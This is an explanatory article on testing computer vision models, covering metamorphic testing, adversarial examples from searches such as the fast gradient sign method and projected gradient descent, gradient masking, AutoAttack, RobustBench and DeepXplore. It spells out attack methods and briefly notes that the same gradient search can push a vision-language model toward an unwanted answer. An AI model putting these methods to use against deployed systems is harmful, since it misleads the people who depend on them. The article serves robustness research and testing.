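# Testing computer vision models with perturbed images and counterexamples

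## What a software test harness checks, and what changes with a vision model

A computer vision model takes an image and returns an answer about it, such as the name of the object in the picture. Developers usually judge the model by its accuracy, the share of correct answers it gives on photos kept out of training. High accuracy doesn't show how the model reaches its answers. If most training photos of cows show grass, then grass predicts "cow" rather well, both in those photos and in a test set from the same source. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the right answer in the data but isn't what makes that answer right.

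Testers can find shortcuts and other faults by changing an image and running the model again. A perturbation is a controlled change to an image, anything from faint pixel noise to the removal of an object. The tester states beforehand what the change should do to the answer, then compares the model's outputs for the original and altered images. A counterexample is a valid input (an image that people still recognise as belonging to the task) for which the model's output violates the stated requirement. Much of this method comes from conventional software testing, and its parts are easiest to see when testing a function that doesn't use machine learning.

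### A unit test and its harness

Binary search finds the position of a number in a sorted list. It looks at the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the number, and repeats. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, use the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 as their example. A programmer who has just written such a function might check it with one line:

`assert search(25, A) == 6`

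because 25 stands sixth in the list A. This is a unit test, a test of one small piece of a program on its own. The test harness is the software around it, which feeds inputs to the system, compares its outputs with what is required and reports failures.

The test case here consists of the input (25 and the list) and the required output, 6. A driver, called a "test runner" in the documentation of Python's built-in testing library *unittest*, runs the test cases and reports the results. The word `assert` marks the assertion, a comparison that stops the test with an error if it is false. The test oracle is whatever decides whether an output is correct, in this case a programmer who got 6 by counting.

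Once a program grows, a coverage measure and a regression suite also matter. A coverage measure records how much of the code the tests have run, most simply as a share of its lines. A regression suite is the set of old test cases that the team reruns after every change to check whether new code has broken something that used to work. Barr, Harman and colleagues point out in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that regression testing assumes the previous version of the program can serve as the oracle for everything it already did.

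A harness can have all of this and still miss a bug. Chen and colleagues planted one in their search function, which resumes two places past the middle instead of one when the number lies in the right half. The search for 25 still happens to return the correct position, 6, but searches for 18 and 40 wrongly return −1, the code for "not in the list". Line coverage doesn't reveal the bug, since searches for 25 and the absent number 5 together run every line of the function and both return the correct result. Chen and colleagues recommended using the passed test to create new ones. If 25 is in position 6, its neighbours must be in positions 5 and 7, and searching for them exposes the bug.

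### The same harness around an image classifier

An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for the strengths of red, green and blue. Many layers of simple arithmetic turn these into one score for each category on a fixed list, and the classifier outputs the category with the highest score. The multipliers in that arithmetic, called weights, come from training on labelled photos rather than from a programmer.

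A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. Usually, one network converts patches of the image into lists of numbers. A language model then processes these with the input text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software picks a token, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete.

The driver carries over easily to both kinds of model. A script can feed ten thousand photos to a classifier as easily as ten thousand numbers to a search function. The assertion is harder because it needs an expected result to compare with the output. Binary search has a written specification, which is to return the position of the number, or −1 if it is absent. Nobody has written one for "cat", and any list of features such as whiskers, ears and legs would fail on a photo that hides them, such as one of a cat asleep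 in a box with its back to the camera.

Barr and colleagues call the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour the test oracle problem, which is older than machine learning. They quote Elaine Weyuker on "non-testable" programs, which people write because they do not know the answer. Vision models do not quite fit that class, because a person can usually recognise a cat at a glance and so can act as the oracle, but human labelling is slow and costs money. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) report in *Machine Learning Testing* that companies commonly buy their labels from outside labelling firms, and that labelling in specialised fields takes expert knowledge.

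With labels in hand, a developer can compute accuracy over *m* test images as

(1/*m*) · Σ I(h(xᵢ) = yᵢ)

where h(xᵢ) is the model's answer for image xᵢ, yᵢ is the human label, and I is 1 when the two agree and 0 otherwise. Marijan and Gotlieb (2022), in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, observe that machine learning researchers mostly mean this calculation when they speak of testing a model, whereas software testers mean checking a system against a range of requirements. The calculation has its uses, but it covers only the images that somebody labelled, and the cow on its grass counts as a success.

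Line coverage is close to useless for testing an image classifier. The code mostly repeats the same arithmetic, so the first photo runs nearly all of it, whatever the photo shows. A good classifier and a bad one may have identical code and differ only in their weights. Researchers have proposed substitutes such as neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose activation passes a threshold for at least one test input. However, Marijan and Gotlieb note that a test suite can reach full neuron coverage and still miss faults.

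Regression testing is also harder with a vision model. A programmer who repairs the search function changes a 2 to a 1 and leaves the rest alone. Retraining a classifier can shift all of its weights at once, so the new version may correct some errors on old images and introduce others. Teams therefore tend to require a minimum score instead of requiring every test to pass. A failed test also doesn't identify a faulty line of code. Zhang and colleagues write that the fault may lie in the training data, the learning program or the underlying software framework.

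### Relations in place of right answers

Some conventional programs have no practical oracle either, and Chen and colleagues dealt with this by checking whether several outputs are consistent with each other. Their example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. On a large network, it is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest. But if every road runs both ways, the distance from a to c must equal the distance from c to a, so the tester can run the program in both directions and compare the results without knowing the correct distance. The tester can also pick a point along the returned route and check that the distance from a to that point plus the distance from there to c equals the total.

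A rule of this kind is called a metamorphic relation. It links the outputs for two or more related inputs, and it can be checked even when the correct output for each is unknown. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form as a relation R over inputs x₁ to xₙ, with n at least 2, and their outputs f(x₁) to f(xₙ). R must hold if the program is correct. The tester transforms a source input into a follow-up input, runs the program on both and checks R. A violation shows that the program has a fault, but a pass is much weaker evidence that it is correct, since a route program that returns 0 for every query passes both of the checks above.

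Researchers began applying the method to images some time ago. *Validating Multimedia Content Moderation Software via Semantic Fusion* (2023) cites as earlier work a set of eight relations that Dwarakanath and colleagues wrote for image classifiers.

Suppose a road-sign classifier h returns "stop" for a photo x of a stop sign. A tester brightens the photo with a script that adds 30 to every colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255. The sign is still a stop sign, so the perturbation is label-preserving, which means it leaves the correct answer unchanged. The classifier should therefore return the same answer for both images, or h(brightened x) = h(x). A test that checks whether the answer stays the same after an irrelevant change is called an invariance test.

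For the other image, the tester replaces the stop sign with a yield sign and leaves the street, light and camera angle unchanged. This produces a counterfactual image, which is edited so that one relevant fact differs from the original. The answer should now become "yield". This is a sensitivity test, in which a relevant change should alter the answer in a known way. Zheng and colleagues describe CheckList, a method for testing language software that has the same two kinds of test, invariance tests and "directional expectation" tests.

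Neither test needs a definition of a stop sign. The invariance test uses the classifier's earlier answer in place of an oracle, and in the sensitivity test the tester knows the right answer from having put the yield sign there. A tester needs both tests to learn much, as four imaginary classifiers show.

| What the classifier uses | Brightened photo (should stay "stop") | Yield sign swapped in (should become "yield") |
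|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it returns "stop" for every image | "stop": pass | "stop": fail |
| The street corner behind the sign | "stop": pass | "stop": fail |
| How dark the sign is overall | "yield": fail | "yield": pass |
| The outline of the sign | "stop": pass | "yield": pass |

Together, the two tests give a working definition of sound knowledge, which is that the model's answer depends on the fact that makes it right. The answer should change with that fact and stay the same when anything else changes. Because the definition is about behaviour, a harness can check it without anyone settling what, if anything, the model understands.

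It can also reveal only what the perturbations test. The classifier that uses the outline passes both tests without using the word on the sign. Whether that is a fault depends on what the tester decides to require, since human drivers also use the octagon when snow covers the lettering. A tester who cares about the word would add an octagon with different lettering.

An invariance test can also pass when both answers are wrong. If the classifier wrongly returns "speed limit" for both the original photo and the brightened copy, the relation holds and the harness reports no failure.

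A test harness for a vision-language model needs to compare the meaning of answers, not their exact wording. The model may output "come to a halt" for one image and "stop completely" for the other, and a harness that compares the strings letter by letter will report a failure even though the answers mean the same thing. Answers can also change by chance. Zheng and colleagues note that the same prompt can produce different responses on different runs because of details of hardware and implementation, sometimes even when the software always picks the most probable token. A changed answer after brightening may therefore have little to do with the brightening. For programs whose output varies from run to run, Barr and colleagues describe relations that testers check statistically. For the stop sign, a tester could ask the question twenty times for each image and compare how often the answer amounts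 to "stop".

A perturbation can also go too far. Adding 30 to each colour value leaves the sign readable, but adding 250 leaves an almost white rectangle, and it would be unreasonable to require a classifier to still return "stop" for it. The image stops being a valid input somewhere between the two, at a point that depends on human eyesight as much as on software. A reported failure may therefore be an error in the test. Zhang and colleagues describe such false alarms as rare in conventional testing but prevalent in machine learning, and attribute their prevalence to the difficulty of obtaining reliable oracles.

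### Testing gives a lower bound

Suppose the tester brightens the stop-sign photo by every whole step from 1 to 60 and the classifier's answer changes at three of them. If all three images are valid, the classifier fails on at least three inputs and may fail on many more. *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) defines testing as running a system under several conditions and watching for defects, and verification as giving convincing grounds to believe that it will behave correctly across a very wide set of circumstances. Testing that finds *n* failures gives only a lower bound on the total number, but a security guarantee needs an upper bound.

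Running more tests cannot cover every possible image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If each can go up by one, go down by one or stay the same, the count of possible images has more than 71,000 digits, and a person would struggle to tell any of them from the original. Testing a random sample of images does give an estimate of the average failure rate, and statistical learning theory can turn that estimate into a guarantee. However, Goodfellow and Papernot remark that engineers seldom use these guarantees because they are so conservative. The guarantees also usually cover only images from the same source as the training data.

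An adversarial example is a counterexample that an attacker finds by searching for the perturbation that most harms the model's answer, rather than by sampling at random. Goodfellow and Papernot warn that a model that withstands a quick search may still fail under a slower, more thorough one, so whether a model passes depends partly on how hard the tester searched.

They considered testing on naturally occurring inputs sufficient where no attacker is involved, which seems too generous. It works if the test photos resemble those the model will be used on, but Zhang and colleagues caution that test data usually doesn't fully represent future data. A classifier that has learned to detect grass instead of cows will fail on a photo of a cow on a beach, even with no attacker.

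Goodfellow and Papernot wrote in 2017 that "so far we only know how to test", rather than verify. Researchers were already building proof methods for neural networks, but these covered only a small neighbourhood around one image, small enough for people to agree that everything inside it belongs to the same class. A proof that the answer stays "stop" at every brightness step from 1 to 60 would hold for one photo of one sign, and a photo of another sign would need a separate proof. Nobody can list all the images that would need one. A full verification would first have to define the set of inputs that the model should classify correctly, which requires the missing specification of "cat".

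## Image classifiers tested with noise too small to see

Brightening a photo adds the same amount to every colour value. If each value can change separately, there are too many possible perturbations to try them all, and random ones rarely cause errors. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used a computer search to find the ones that do. A change too small to see cannot alter what a photo shows, so it shouldn't alter the classifier's answer. This is one of the mildest invariance requirements a classifier can be tested on.

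### The first searches

Szegedy and colleagues started with an image x that the network classified correctly and chose a wrong label l. They then looked for the smallest perturbation r that would make the network classify x + r as l, with every pixel value still between 0 and 1. Finding the smallest r exactly is too hard, so they approximated it with an optimisation routine that adjusted the pixels to lower the network's loss for l, with a penalty on the size of r. The loss measures how far the network's output is from a given label, and training normally reduces it.

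"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports a search for changes too small to see that make a classifier mislabel an image. The search succeeded on every image tested. The tests covered small networks that read handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, a network trained on about 10 million YouTube images, and AlexNet, which sorts photos from the large ImageNet collection into categories. AlexNet labeled a random selection of photos "ostrich" after their pixel values were changed by an average of 0.0065 on a scale of 0 to 1, which is less than two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

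Random noise of similar strength caused few additional errors, so testing with random noise alone would have missed this weakness. Three of the digit networks had error rates of about 2%, and random noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 raised these to 2.6% at most. Noise of the same strength found by the search caused an error on every digit. Szegedy and colleagues also tried random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable, and about half the answers were still right.

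To check whether the fault was specific to one network, the researchers split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves and trained networks on each. Adversarial examples made for a network from the first half fooled a network of the same design from the second half only 5.9% of the time, not far above its ordinary error rate of 2.1%. When they strengthened the perturbations to a standard deviation of 0.1, the rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that strength, so the two networks shared part of the weakness despite being trained on different images.

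Szegedy and colleagues had no firm explanation for adversarial examples. They suggested that these might be so improbable that a test set hardly ever contains one, yet so densely spread that one lies close to almost every test image, much as a rational number lies close to any point on a line.

### Why tiny changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that deep networks misclassify these images because the networks are too linear. This explanation was simpler than earlier speculation, which had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

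A linear classifier computes a score w·x by multiplying each input value by a weight and adding the results. Adding a perturbation η to the input changes the score to w·x + w·η. If no value may change by more than ε, an attacker changes the score most by moving every value by the full ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. With n weights of average magnitude m, the score shifts by εmn.

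Suppose an image has 10,000 values, every weight has size 0.01, and each value may change by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each change then shifts the score by 0.0003. If the signs of the changes all match the signs of the weights, the shifts add up to 3.0. If the signs are random, most of the shifts cancel and the typical total is √10,000 × 0.0003, or 0.03. A classifier that had decided between two classes by a margin of 1 would easily withstand the random noise but fail under the aligned noise, even though each value changes by the same amount in both cases. The ratio between the two totals is √n for an image with n values, so it grows with image size and reaches about 388 for a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values.

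A deep network has no single list of weights whose signs an attacker could copy, but calculus supplies a local substitute. The gradient ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y) gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss J rises as that value rises. Here θ stands for the network's weights and y for the correct label. Goodfellow and colleagues set the perturbation to

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

and called this the fast gradient sign method. Each value goes up by ε if that raises the loss, and down by ε otherwise. This takes one gradient calculation, of the kind that training performs over and over, and no search at all.

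The best-known example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* is a photo of a panda, which the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change of 0.007 per value, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store, GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. On MNIST, much larger changes of up to 0.25 per value left the digits readable, but one network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. The error rate of a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%.

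Those results fit the linear account but don't prove it for deep networks. Many networks are linear in pieces. The space of possible images divides into regions, and the output is exactly linear inside each one. The main assumption of the linear account is that an image and its adversarial example share a region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly and found that they lay in different regions, and that the output was markedly less linear in the direction of the adversarial example than in a random direction. The sum over 10,000 weights shows how small changes can add up, but the linear account looks doubtful as a full explanation of why deep networks fail. The attack works whether or not that explanation is right.

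### Searching harder, and robust accuracy

A gradient computed at the original photo may be a poor guide a short distance away, so one large step is a crude search. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, favoured many small steps, with a fresh gradient at each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

L is again the loss and α is the step size. Π is the projection, which pulls back any value that has moved more than ε from the original. Suppose ε is 8 on the scale of 0 to 255 and the step size is 2. A value that starts at 100 may then climb to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and it stays at 108 unless the gradient changes sign. This method is called projected gradient descent. A tester usually starts it from a random point within ε of the original and may repeat it from several random points.

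Mądry and colleagues also stated clearly what such a search is trying to measure, which is the worst loss that any permitted perturbation can cause. Applied to accuracy, the same idea gives robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly under the worst perturbation the test finds within a set limit. In the ideal case, where the test always finds the worst one, it equals

(1/*m*) · Σ min I(h(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ)

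where the minimum runs over every perturbation δ that changes no value by more than ε, and the rest is the formula for ordinary accuracy. An image counts only if the answer is right for every permitted version of it, so a classifier that returns the same answer for everything no longer passes.

Nobody can compute that minimum exactly for a large network in reasonable time. Because testing gives only a lower bound on failures, the robust accuracy that a tester measures is an upper bound on the true figure. How loose the bound is depends on the search, as Mądry and colleagues' own results show. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photos in ten categories, and a network that they had trained on adversarial examples to make it more resistant. With a limit of 8, they measured:

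| Test | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Unaltered photos | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method, one step | 56.1% |
| Projected gradient search, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| Projected gradient search, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The network is the same in every row, so using only the one-step test would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

Mądry and colleagues did not think a better search would have pushed the figure far lower. They ran the search from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few images. The runs ended at many different perturbed images, but the final losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no method relying on gradients alone would find perturbations with much higher losses, though they allowed that isolated ones might exist.

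### Masked gradients

These attacks rely on a gradient that guides the search in a useful direction. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at the machine learning conference ICLR 2018. The designers had claimed that these defences held even against attackers with full access to the network. Seven owed their apparent strength to gradients that were missing, wrong or random, a condition known as gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, within the limits the designers had set.

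A defence called thermometer encoding shows how masking works. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The values 0.61 and 0.69 produce the same row, because the row changes only when the value crosses a level. The gradient is zero between levels and doesn't exist at them, so ordinary gradient search has no direction to follow. The designers wrote a special attack for their encoding, trained the network against it, and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.031, about 8 out of 255.

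Athalye and colleagues ran the image through the network as usual but replaced the staircase-shaped encoding with a smooth ramp when calculating gradients. The resulting gradients were slightly wrong but close enough to guide the attack, which cut accuracy to 30%. A network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method, without the encoding, kept an accuracy of about 50% under attack.

Other defences masked the gradient by different means, and each needed its own remedy:

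| Defence | What spoiled the gradient | Accuracy in the designers' test | Accuracy after a better search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | Flat steps and jumps | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding of the photo (ImageNet) | A different gradient on every run | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which "purifies" the photo first (CIFAR-10) | A very long calculation along which the gradient fades | 46% | 9% |

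The better search handled the random resizing by averaging gradients over many random sizes. The designers had considered attacking a larger set of random choices but dismissed this as computationally impossible.

In software testing terms, the first set of results were false passes. The assertion and the oracle were correct, but the harness's input generator had stopped working without reporting an error.

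Athalye and colleagues listed several signs that a gradient search for adversarial examples is faulty. An attacker who can read the network's weights should do at least as well as one who cannot. Thermometer encoding failed this check, because adversarial examples made on a different network cut accuracy to 67%, while the designers' attack, with full access, left it at 80%. An attack that takes many small steps should succeed more often than one that takes a single step. Raising the limit on the noise should produce more failures, and with no limit accuracy should reach zero, because the attacker can then replace the photo with anything. If 100,000 random samples turn up an adversarial example that the gradient search missed, the gradient search is faulty. Passing all these checks still doesn't prove that the search was thorough.

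### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Part of the problem was that designers tuned the attacks they used to test their own defences. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) replaced these with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the tester to adjust.

Two of the four attacks are versions of projected gradient search that choose their own step size and differ only in the loss they try to raise. They begin with steps of twice the limit, halve them whenever progress stalls, and then resume from the point with the highest loss so far. The usual loss, cross-entropy, fails when a network is so confident that the probability of the correct label rounds to 1, because the computed gradient is then zero. A designer can cause this by accident by training a network whose scores are very large. Croce and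 Hein's alternative loss divides the gap between the correct label's score and the best rival score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying every score by a thousand doesn't change it.

The choice of loss can greatly affect how well an attack works. One CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 81.3% of the unaltered photos. The cross-entropy version of the attack reduced its accuracy only to 79.7%, which looks like near-perfect resistance, but the version with the new loss reduced it to 41.2%.

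The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients, so masking has much less effect on it. On another CIFAR-10 network, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.3% to 20.4%. AutoAttack counts a photo as a failure if any of the four attacks succeeds on it. This lowered the network's accuracy to 18.5%, compared with the 52.4% that the network's designers had reported.

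Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers, excluding defences that use randomness. For 48 of them, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. For the other network, the two figures differed by 0.03 points. One MNIST defence fell from a reported 64.25% to zero. Accuracy dropped much less for networks trained by Mądry and colleagues' method, such as one on CIFAR-10 that fell from 47.0% to 44.0%. This supports the conjecture about gradient search, at least for networks that don't mask their gradients.

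The highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in that comparison was 59.5%, with a noise limit of 8 out of 255. The one network tested on ImageNet reached 27.6% with a limit of 4 out of 255. Both figures are from 2020 and don't indicate the current record.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, turned the procedure into a public leaderboard, which came to cover more than 120 evaluated models, and a library from which others can download many of them. The standard score comes from AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein had recommended only as a minimum test. The leaderboard reflects this by letting a result be updated if someone finds a stronger attack. Each entry shows both the AutoAttack score and the best known accuracy, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), which itself uses a program to assemble new combinations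 of attacks.

RobustBench lists only models built for robustness, so it doesn't show how much less accurate they are than ordinary models on unaltered photos. *VanillaBench* (2026) adds ordinary models for comparison. It finds that the newest robust models have narrowed this gap, but that it is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with a hundred categories. Researchers disagree about whether the gap is unavoidable or results from imperfect training.

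The leaderboard is for image classifiers. In principle, the same search applies to a vision-language model, because the probability of each next token also has a gradient with respect to the pixels. A tester can pick an unwanted answer and look for noise that makes it more likely.

### What the failure says about the model's knowledge

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from adversarial examples that even classifiers with excellent test scores are not learning the true concepts that determine the correct label. They compared these classifiers to a "Potemkin village", a façade that looks right on naturally occurring images but turns out to be fake on other inputs.

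The panda is equally visible in both photos, but the classifier's answer changed, so the answer must depend on something other than what people see as the panda. This doesn't show that what the classifier relies on is an empty façade.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the noise consists of real patterns found in photos, which go with the correct label but which people don't notice. Their main evidence was a relabelling experiment. They took the CIFAR-10 training photos, picked a class at random for each, and added faint noise until an ordinary classifier returned that class. They then labelled the photo with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, since a clear photo of a dog may have the label "ship". Yet a new classifier trained on it correctly classified about 63% of unaltered test photos,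 compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

A stricter version of the experiment relabeled every image with the next class on the list, so all the dogs, for instance, received the same wrong label. A classifier that learned from the visible animals would be wrong nearly every time on the real test photos. The classifier trained on these images still got about 44% right. It can only have learned this from the noise, so the noise must contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photos of the assigned class.

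These patterns helped classify new photos, which is good evidence that they are not an empty façade. The result doesn't establish that every adversarial perturbation works this way. The test photos also came from the same collection as the training photos, so the patterns might fail on photos from another source.

Both sides accept that the classifier uses something people don't. Ilyas and colleagues add that training rewarded only correct labels, so a faint pattern that predicts the label was rewarded as much as a visible ear. But if sound knowledge means that the answer depends on the fact that makes it right, the faint patterns are shortcuts, however well they predict, because a picture of a dog would still show a dog without them. In that sense, the counterexample shows a departure from sound knowledge, and the relabelling experiment shows what kind of departure it is.

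A pass is harder to interpret than a failure, because high robust accuracy rules out dependence on patterns fainter than the noise limit but is very weak evidence about larger shortcuts such as the background. Changing every pixel value by at most 8 out of 255 cannot turn a meadow into a beach, so a classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them could withstand all the permitted noise and score well.

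### Does anyone attack this way?

Researchers often justified these tests as security work. The tests assume an attacker who is given a random photo and may only change it imperceptibly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service where that restriction made sense and could not find a compelling example.

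Real attackers don't have to keep their changes too small to see. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match wants to evade an automatic copyright filter, but viewers will tolerate cropping or a thick border. A vandal who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. The usual limit on pixel changes is also a poor measure of what people notice, since shifting a photo sideways by one pixel is barely visible but can change many pixel values a great deal.

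Gilmer and colleagues then tested the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, the best defence known for that dataset at the time, against visible changes that left the digit readable. When they altered only the background, accuracy fell to zero. In another test, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle and needed a median of six attempts to find an error.

They also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered photos until the model misclassifies one. A defence that lowers accuracy on such photos makes this attack easier. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, for example, classified 95.2% of unaltered photos correctly with ordinary training and 87.3% with training on adversarial examples, so its error rate on them rose from 4.8% to 12.7%.

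Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed in a separate subsection. He argued that for security, the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them against other models. The fast gradient sign method tries only one of the vast number of possible images near each photo, and most undefended models misclassify it. He wanted researchers to weight accuracy with and without an attacker by how often they expect one to be present. In one comparison he had worked on, a defence was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

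The other reply is to drop the security claim but keep the test. Gilmer and colleagues recall that the 2014 paper treated small perturbations as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate. Such changes don't alter the correct label, so the tester knows the right answer for a new image without asking anyone. This solves the oracle problem for a tiny region around each labelled photo. Goodfellow defended such work as basic research into the shortcomings of deep networks, and his co-authors agreed that errors found this way are still errors and worth removing if possible.

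Researchers had hoped that whatever solved the toy problem would also solve harder ones. By 2018 Gilmer and colleagues judged that this had not happened, because the best methods simply trained for the metric and their gains didn't carry over to other kinds of change. Despite their criticism, testing with invisible noise still works quite well for checking whether a classifier depends on patterns that people cannot see, but the criticism mostly undermines its use as a measure of how safe a deployed system is from attack.

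## DeepXplore and the attempt to measure test coverage

When a change to an image is visible, such as a heavy shadow over a road, a person may have to label each new image by hand. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) tried to avoid that work by borrowing two techniques from software testing. One was differential testing, which runs several programs written for the same task on the same input and compares their outputs. Testers had already used it on C compilers and PDF viewers. The other was coverage, which normally measures how many lines of a program's code the tests run. *DeepXplore* applied it to neurons, the small units of arithmetic that make up a network's layers.

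### Models as each other's oracle

Suppose three networks receive the same camera image, and two steer left while the third steers right. At least one is probably wrong, and the tester can tell this without knowing the correct direction.

DeepXplore searches for such pictures. It starts from a photo on which all the networks agree, picks one network at random as the dissenter, and changes the photo to raise this sum:

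Σ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

Here c is the class that every network gave the original photo, and Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to that class for the altered photo x. The Σ adds this probability across all the networks except the dissenter j, so the sum is high while they still classify the photo as c. The dissenter's probability is subtracted, so lowering it raises the total. fₙ(x) is the output of a neuron n that no test has activated yet. The tester sets λ₁ and λ₂ to weight the dissenter's term and the neuron's term, respectively.

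For images, Pei and colleagues mostly used λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1. Suppose two networks give "car" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the network being pushed to disagree gives it 0.9, and the unused neuron outputs 0.1. The sum is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.81. If darkening the photo slightly changes these four numbers to 0.85, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the sum, which the search tries to maximize, rises to 1.08.

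The tool computes the gradient of the sum with respect to the pixels, as the noise searches do, to find which change raises the sum. It then restricts the change to one that could occur when a camera takes a photo. Under the lighting restriction, it averages the gradient over the whole image and moves every colour value by the same step, up if the average is positive and down if it is negative. A downward step of 10 changes a pixel with the values 120, 90 and 60 to 110, 80 and 50. The tool runs all the networks on the darker photo. If they still agree, it takes another step. If the dissenter's answer differs from the rest, it saves the photo, records which neurons the photo activated and moves on to the next one. Two other restrictions imitate a small rectangle blocking part of the lens and specks of dirt on it.

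Pei and colleagues tested fifteen networks, three for each of five datasets. The image datasets were MNIST, ImageNet and road photos from a self-driving challenge run by the online school Udacity. The other two contained PDF files and Android apps, which the networks classified as harmless or malicious. For one road photo, a network steered left, but for a slightly darker copy it steered right, into a guardrail.

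The search started from 2,000 random test inputs for each dataset. It found 1,969 to 1,996 disagreements for each ImageNet network, 1,720 to 1,930 for each driving network and 827 to 1,968 for each digit network. On a laptop, finding each disagreement took less than a second on average.

A disagreement between networks doesn't show which one is wrong, so Pei and colleagues labeled new images by majority vote among the networks. They added 100 of these images to each digit network's training set, which improved accuracy by 1 to 3% more than adding 100 random or adversarial images did. This suggests the majority was right often enough to be useful, at least on handwritten digits.

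Differential testing also misses any mistake that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues considered such mistakes unlikely because developers mostly build and train their networks independently. But the networks in each group learned from the same dataset, so their independence is doubtful.

Szegedy and colleagues had found that digit networks shared some of their weakness to noise even when trained on separate halves of MNIST. If three networks have all learned to detect grass instead of cows, they will all miss a cow on a beach, and because they agree, the harness will report no failure.

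### Counting neurons

The part of the sum with λ₂ is there to make the tests varied. Without it, the search might keep finding the same fault in slightly different photos. Pei and colleagues measured variety by neuron coverage, which for a test set T and a threshold t is

NC(T, t) = (number of neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one input in T) / (number of neurons)

Take a network with five neurons and a threshold of 0.5:

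| Neuron | Output for photo 1 | Output for photo 2 | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | Yes |
| B | 0.7 | 0.8 | Yes |
| C | 0.0 | 0.6 | Yes |
| D | 0.3 | 0.2 | No |
| E | 0.0 | 0.1 | No |

Photo 1 covers A and B, or 40% of the neurons. Photo 2 adds C and raises coverage to 60%. If the tester lowers the threshold to 0.25, D also counts and coverage rises to 80%, although the photos and the network have not changed.

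Pei and colleagues compared this measure with code coverage by running ten random test inputs through each network. They counted the lines of Python used in training and testing, and set the neuron threshold at 0.75.

| Dataset | Code coverage | Neuron coverage, three networks |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 32.7%, 33.1%, 25.7% |
| ImageNet | 100% | 1.5%, 1.1%, 0.3% |
| Driving | 100% | 2.5%, 3.1%, 3.9% |
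| PDF files | 100% | 19.8%, 17.3%, 17.3% |
| Android apps | 100% | 16.8%, 10%, 28.6% |

Pei and colleagues concluded that neuron coverage measures a test's thoroughness much better than code coverage does. The table confirms that code coverage is useless here, but it shows only that high neuron coverage is harder to reach, not that tests with high neuron coverage find more faults. The low figures are also partly due to the threshold. Where layers had different output ranges, Pei and colleagues rescaled each layer so that its weakest neuron scored 0 and its strongest 1. A threshold of 0.75 then excludes every neuron outside the top quarter of that range.

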